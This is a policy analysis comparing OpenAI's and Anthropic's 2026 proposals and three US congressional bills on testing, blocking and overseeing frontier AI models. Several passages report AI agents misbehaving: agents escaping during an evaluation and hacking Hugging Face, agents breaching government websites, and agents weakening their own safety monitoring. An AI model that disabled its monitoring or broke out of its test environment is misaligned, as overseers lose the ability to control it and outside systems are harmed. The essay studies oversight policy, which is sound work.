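OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would test each model together with its safeguards and could recommend improvements, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded to them.

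If CAISI reported that a new model could plan an attack on a water system and that its safeguards often failed, the developer could still release the model the next day. It would have to publish the warning, which might put off customers, and if an attack followed, the victims could show a court that the company knew of the risk. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" that would free companies from responsibility for severe harms. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI states this only as a principle, so its effect would depend on Congress turning it into a workable standard. Even a good standard would have limited influence on a company that could pay for only a fraction of the damage.

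CAISI would also have a legal deadline. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The tests would become compulsory only once CAISI had the expertise to run them. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with their releases. Congress could make the rule nearly meaningless by leaving CAISI's budget at about $15 million. OpenAI does ask for proper funding, faster hiring at competitive pay, and access to classified computers.

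Without any deadline, a short-staffed agency would delay harmless models too, so some time limit seems sensible. It could be more flexible than OpenAI's, for example by giving CAISI one extension if its early results were worrying.

### Anthropic's proposal: several ways to block a model

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers publish a risk report every six months and regularly have an independent evaluator review it. The evaluator would read the unredacted report, try the company's most capable models, ask questions, and publish its own judgement, including any disagreement about how dangerous the models were.

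A government agency would then examine the documents. It could act in four situations:

- the developer had not completed or published the required documents
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

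Anthropic lists ways to limit this power and lets legislators choose among them. Congress could make the agency ask a court for each remedy, with temporary orders for emergencies. It could require the agency to treat equally capable models alike. It could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk, which would have stopped officials from withdrawing Claude Fable 5 based on an evaluation they never published. But if the evaluator missed the threat to the water system and the agency's own experts spotted it, this last limit would force them to leave the model on sale.

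Anthropic's framework also requires less than OpenAI's just before a launch. A developer would have to publish a system card with each substantially more capable model. But the outside evaluator would work on a regular schedule and would not have to finish before every release, so the public could be using a dangerous model before anyone outside the company had assessed it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
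|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the most capable models; no figure | Developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; AI that speeds up its own development | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated research that makes these worse |
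| Outside checks | CAISI test before public release, yearly audit, periodic technical assessments | Independent evaluator, starting within six months of enactment |
| Incident reports | Required; no deadline given | Within 15 days |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences"; no amounts | Fines that rise with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue; no rates |
| Power to block | None | Yes, in the four situations above |
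| State laws | Congress should override those on the same risks | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as this framework, and then narrowly |

### What each company stands to gain

Under its proposal, OpenAI would keep control of its release dates and get a single national rule, in exchange for taking a test that it could not fail. It also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. That would be a reasonable precaution for government offices, but it would also keep some competitors out of a large market, particularly foreign developers that never submit their models to CAISI.

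Anthropic already publishes system cards and a safety framework, so its proposal would require rivals to do work that it does voluntarily. The proposal would also create official channels for reporting distillation, the method the White House has accused Moonshot of using to copy Fable. But Anthropic chose a compute threshold one-tenth of California's, which would probably bring in many of its own 2026 models that were too small for SB 53. That choice is hard to explain by self-interest alone.

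Both companies would gain if the government certified frontier models as tested, because customers might then trust the models more. A small developer that trains large models but earns little would fall outside Anthropic's thresholds. Startups would therefore avoid the cost of regulation, but one that built a dangerous model would also avoid scrutiny.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic then drafted a bill narrower than its own framework. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company had been showing legislators the confidential draft, which Politico obtained in October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a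 cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The bill would also override some state laws.

The draft's requirement that a risk be "imminent" could decide many cases. The order against Fable 5 would probably have failed this test, since the flaws that Amazon's researchers got the model to find were minor and already known, and that counts in the draft's favour. But if a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the amateur might still need a year to buy equipment and practise, so the risk would be foreseeable and enormous long before it was imminent. Anthropic's June framework required only a "significant" risk.

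Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. One possible reason is that a court would hesitate to let officials use export controls against a model that Congress had barred them from blocking. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

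An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the draft represented the framework the company had advocated since June. This is only partly convincing, because the framework offered narrow powers as one of several options and set strict conditions for overriding state laws. Four days after Politico's story, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of the draft.

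### The three bills

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the bills. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they had released seven weeks earlier, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

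Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The comparison below draws mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
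|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
| Who sets standards | No binding federal safety standards | A federal regulator decides whether to approve each model | The government sets standards that models must meet |
| Who can block | The government, if it finds a model dangerous | The government, by withholding approval | The commerce secretary, with separate emergency powers |
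| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Distinctive feature | The least prescriptive of the three | A licence before release | Liability for harm to third parties; possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

Suppose the test results are unclear for the model that might help attack a water system. Under FRONTIER, the developer could release it unless officials stepped in. Under MONITOR, the developer would have to wait until officials approved it. Under SAFE, the evaluators would compare the model with a federal standard, so the outcome would depend on how that standard dealt with uncertainty.

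SAFE is also the only one of the three in which Hashim and colleagues single out an ambitious liability rule. The rule would make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. If a business told an AI agent to tidy the business's files and the agent deleted a supplier's records, the supplier could seek compensation from the developer. The developer knows more than the supplier about how the agent behaves and is better able to prevent the accident.

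The objection is that the business may have given the agent far more access than it needed. If the developer paid regardless, its customers would have less reason to be careful. A court could divide the cost between the developer and the customer, but the developer might still refuse to sell agents for difficult work. The rule also seems better suited to accidents than to crime, because a criminal who tells a model to attack a hospital intends the result.

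### The 18-month delay

Most of SAFE would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If METR's estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months continued to hold, the length of tasks that models can complete would double five times in that period. A maximum task length of 27 hours would grow to 864 hours, or more than five months of full-time human work.

The government would need some of that time to recruit evaluators, write standards, and arrange secure access to each company. If officials hurried, they might adopt tests that soon became useless or standards that no developer could meet.

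The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, so for most of the 18 months the secretary could halt a model before the detailed standards were ready. This is uncomfortably close to what happened with Fable 5. An important difference is that Congress would have authorised the power and said when to use it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a targeted power for "a serious and immediate danger" and promises due process. How well this protected developers would depend on how quickly they could challenge an order.

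### Why the bills stopped overriding state laws

Preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, was central to the debate in June. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good.

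The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft did not require actual harm before an event counted as a critical safety incident. That would have made it easier to cover an event like the July hack of Hugging Face, which California's law did not cover. But unlike the state laws, the draft left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, and states might have been unable to fill that gap for three years.

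The July version of FRONTIER was narrower. It would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill. In September, Senate negotiators were still combining a duty of care and a power to block models with a provision overriding state laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws.

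Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. The practical argument for letting states do this is that federal definitions will contain mistakes and Congress may take years to correct them.

The change also strengthens the industry's long-standing objection to a patchwork of state rules. Dean Ball, who with Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models, has drafted a statute that would give the federal government control over developers' obligations. In it, he argues that differing state rules on designing, training, testing and releasing models discourage innovation and hinder competition, especially for startups and open-source developers. States would keep authority over how people use AI and over general laws, such as those on contracts and civil rights.

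This objection is strongest against MONITOR, because a company could wait for federal approval and then find that California requires a different test. A national licence would at least give the company certainty after the wait. The objection is weaker while the state laws remain nearly identical.

Congress could reduce the duplication without stopping states from setting stricter rules. OpenAI suggests common standards that would let a single audit count in several jurisdictions. A state could then test for a danger that the federal government had ignored and accept the federal results for everything else.

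### Government testers or private verifiers

FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations, like those that California plans to approve. Supporters argue that officials cannot keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, backed the July version of FRONTIER in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. He said that writing perfect rules and freezing them would not work, and preferred a "competitive market of independent verifiers" who were accountable for real-world outcomes. A verifier that invented a better test could sell it immediately, whereas an agency might spend months consulting the public about it.

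Sexton worried that such verifiers would become rubber stamps for the developers that pay them. Anthropic calls a developer's search for a lenient examiner "evaluator shopping". Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of five evaluators has an independent 80% chance of finding it. If the government assigns one at random, there is a 20% chance that the evaluator misses the fault. If the developer can quietly try all five and publish the most favorable result, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

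Anthropic's framework has good remedies for this, including random assignment, public ratings of evaluators and a common fund to pay them. Its leaked bill was weaker, because it let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that wrote a damning report would still be paid under that rule, but the developer would be unlikely to hire it again.

Government evaluators, as in SAFE, would not have to please the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks they could also be faster, since there are only about five frontier developers and a private industry would have to start almost from nothing. The workload seems manageable. If five developers each submitted six models a year, and a team of ten needed three weeks per model, two teams could evaluate them all in 45 weeks. The government would need more people to examine internal models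 as well, or to handle several launches at once.

Government testers also have access to secrets that private firms usually lack. OpenAI says no company can replicate the government's classified intelligence and its expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. An evaluator who knows what a real weapons programme struggled with can judge whether a model's answer would have helped. But a government has its own uses for dangerous abilities. If its testers found that a model could break into foreign networks, intelligence officials might want early access to it, which could influence how the government handled the release.

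A private evaluator that worked for several developers would learn each one's confidential methods, and its staff might later take jobs with a competing developer. Anthropic would require evaluators to protect confidential information and suggests waiting periods before their staff change jobs. Government evaluators based inside a company would need similar rules, especially if they hoped to work for the company later.

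The risk of political pressure is the best reason to keep at least some testing outside the government. SAFE's evaluators would work under the department that sent the letter about Fable 5. An official who wanted to punish a company could press the evaluators to delay their report or emphasise its worst findings. Private evaluators are less exposed to this pressure, but they may still need the same department's permission to operate. If the department could remove a verifier from its register, it could threaten the verifier without speaking to the developer.

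The two approaches can be combined so that each provides a check on the other. A public body could choose and pay private evaluators to do the routine tests, while a small government team ran the classified tests and repeated a sample of the routine ones. If both groups had to publish their reasons, a politically convenient result would be easier to notice. This would cost more than either system alone, but two teams of ten are cheap compared with a frontier training run.

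### Whether release is the right moment to intervene

The Hugging Face hack, which happened during testing, was not an isolated case. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Later that month, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some of the outside systems AI companies' agents breached during testing were government websites.

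OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so the number does not show how common such failures are or whether its agents are worse than anyone else's.

SAFE would also require tests before internal deployment. This might not have prevented the hack, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation. If a model's first serious test is also its first chance to escape, the law needs rules for how to run the test. For instance, developers might have to disconnect the test computers from the internet or have someone ready to stop the agents. Such rules would cost developers much less than delaying a launch.

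Neither company's proposal handles incidents like this one well. OpenAI would require reports of incidents involving "deployed models", which might not include a model under evaluation. Anthropic's framework counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, the same condition that excluded the hack from California's law. The framework has a separate category for models that deceive their developers, but it applies only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

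Both companies accept that tests before launch are insufficient. OpenAI proposes periodic assessments of powerful internal models and the security around them. Anthropic proposes risk reports every six months, which would cover any internal model substantially riskier than those the company sells. But if METR's trend continues, models could handle tasks about three times as long by the time the next report appeared. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may need to report more often if progress accelerates.

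A blocking power could also apply before launch. The July FRONTIER Act includes a power to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A separate House bill from the same month would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Officials could use either power only after learning of the danger, and for a model inside a company they would usually depend on the developer, an evaluator or a whistleblower to tell them.

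### Limits on how fast AI improves itself

Internal deployment can be risky even if a model does not escape. A developer can use its best model to help design the next one, which may then be better at designing its own successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. OpenAI reports early signs of it and expects it to increase competition between companies and countries. A model that was never released could still have large effects if it made its successors much more capable.

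SAFE would let CAISI impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what developers put into building their models, and require a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other major bill goes this far. The milder Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how much AI systems contribute to building new ones, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

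Any limit on growth would be hard to write. A developer might accidentally exceed a limit on abilities and find out only when testing the finished model. Computing power would be easier for officials to measure, but better algorithms could raise abilities without more of it. The human oversight requirement seems more practical, although a person who approves a thousand experiments a day cannot meaningfully oversee them.

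Competition is the strongest argument against such limits on research. They would slow research directly, unlike a short review before release, and would not apply to a laboratory in Beijing. They might also delay defensive tools that hospitals and banks need.

Supporters can point out that the industry has asked for something similar. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. In September, OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down and paused training of its most capable models. But the July statement asked for an international effort, while SAFE would bind only developers within reach of US law. A national limit, which nobody has tried, could make an international agreement easier to reach by showing that inspectors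 can check compliance, or harder by removing the other side's reason to negotiate.

### Whether Congress will pass any of them

Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, when legislators will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed.

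President Trump, who called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September, could veto any bill Congress passes. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none.

The Democrats have not decided how to proceed either. Some incoming House committee leaders oppose creating a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. The states may act first. Democrats will have full control of six more state governments, and Florida has already tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.
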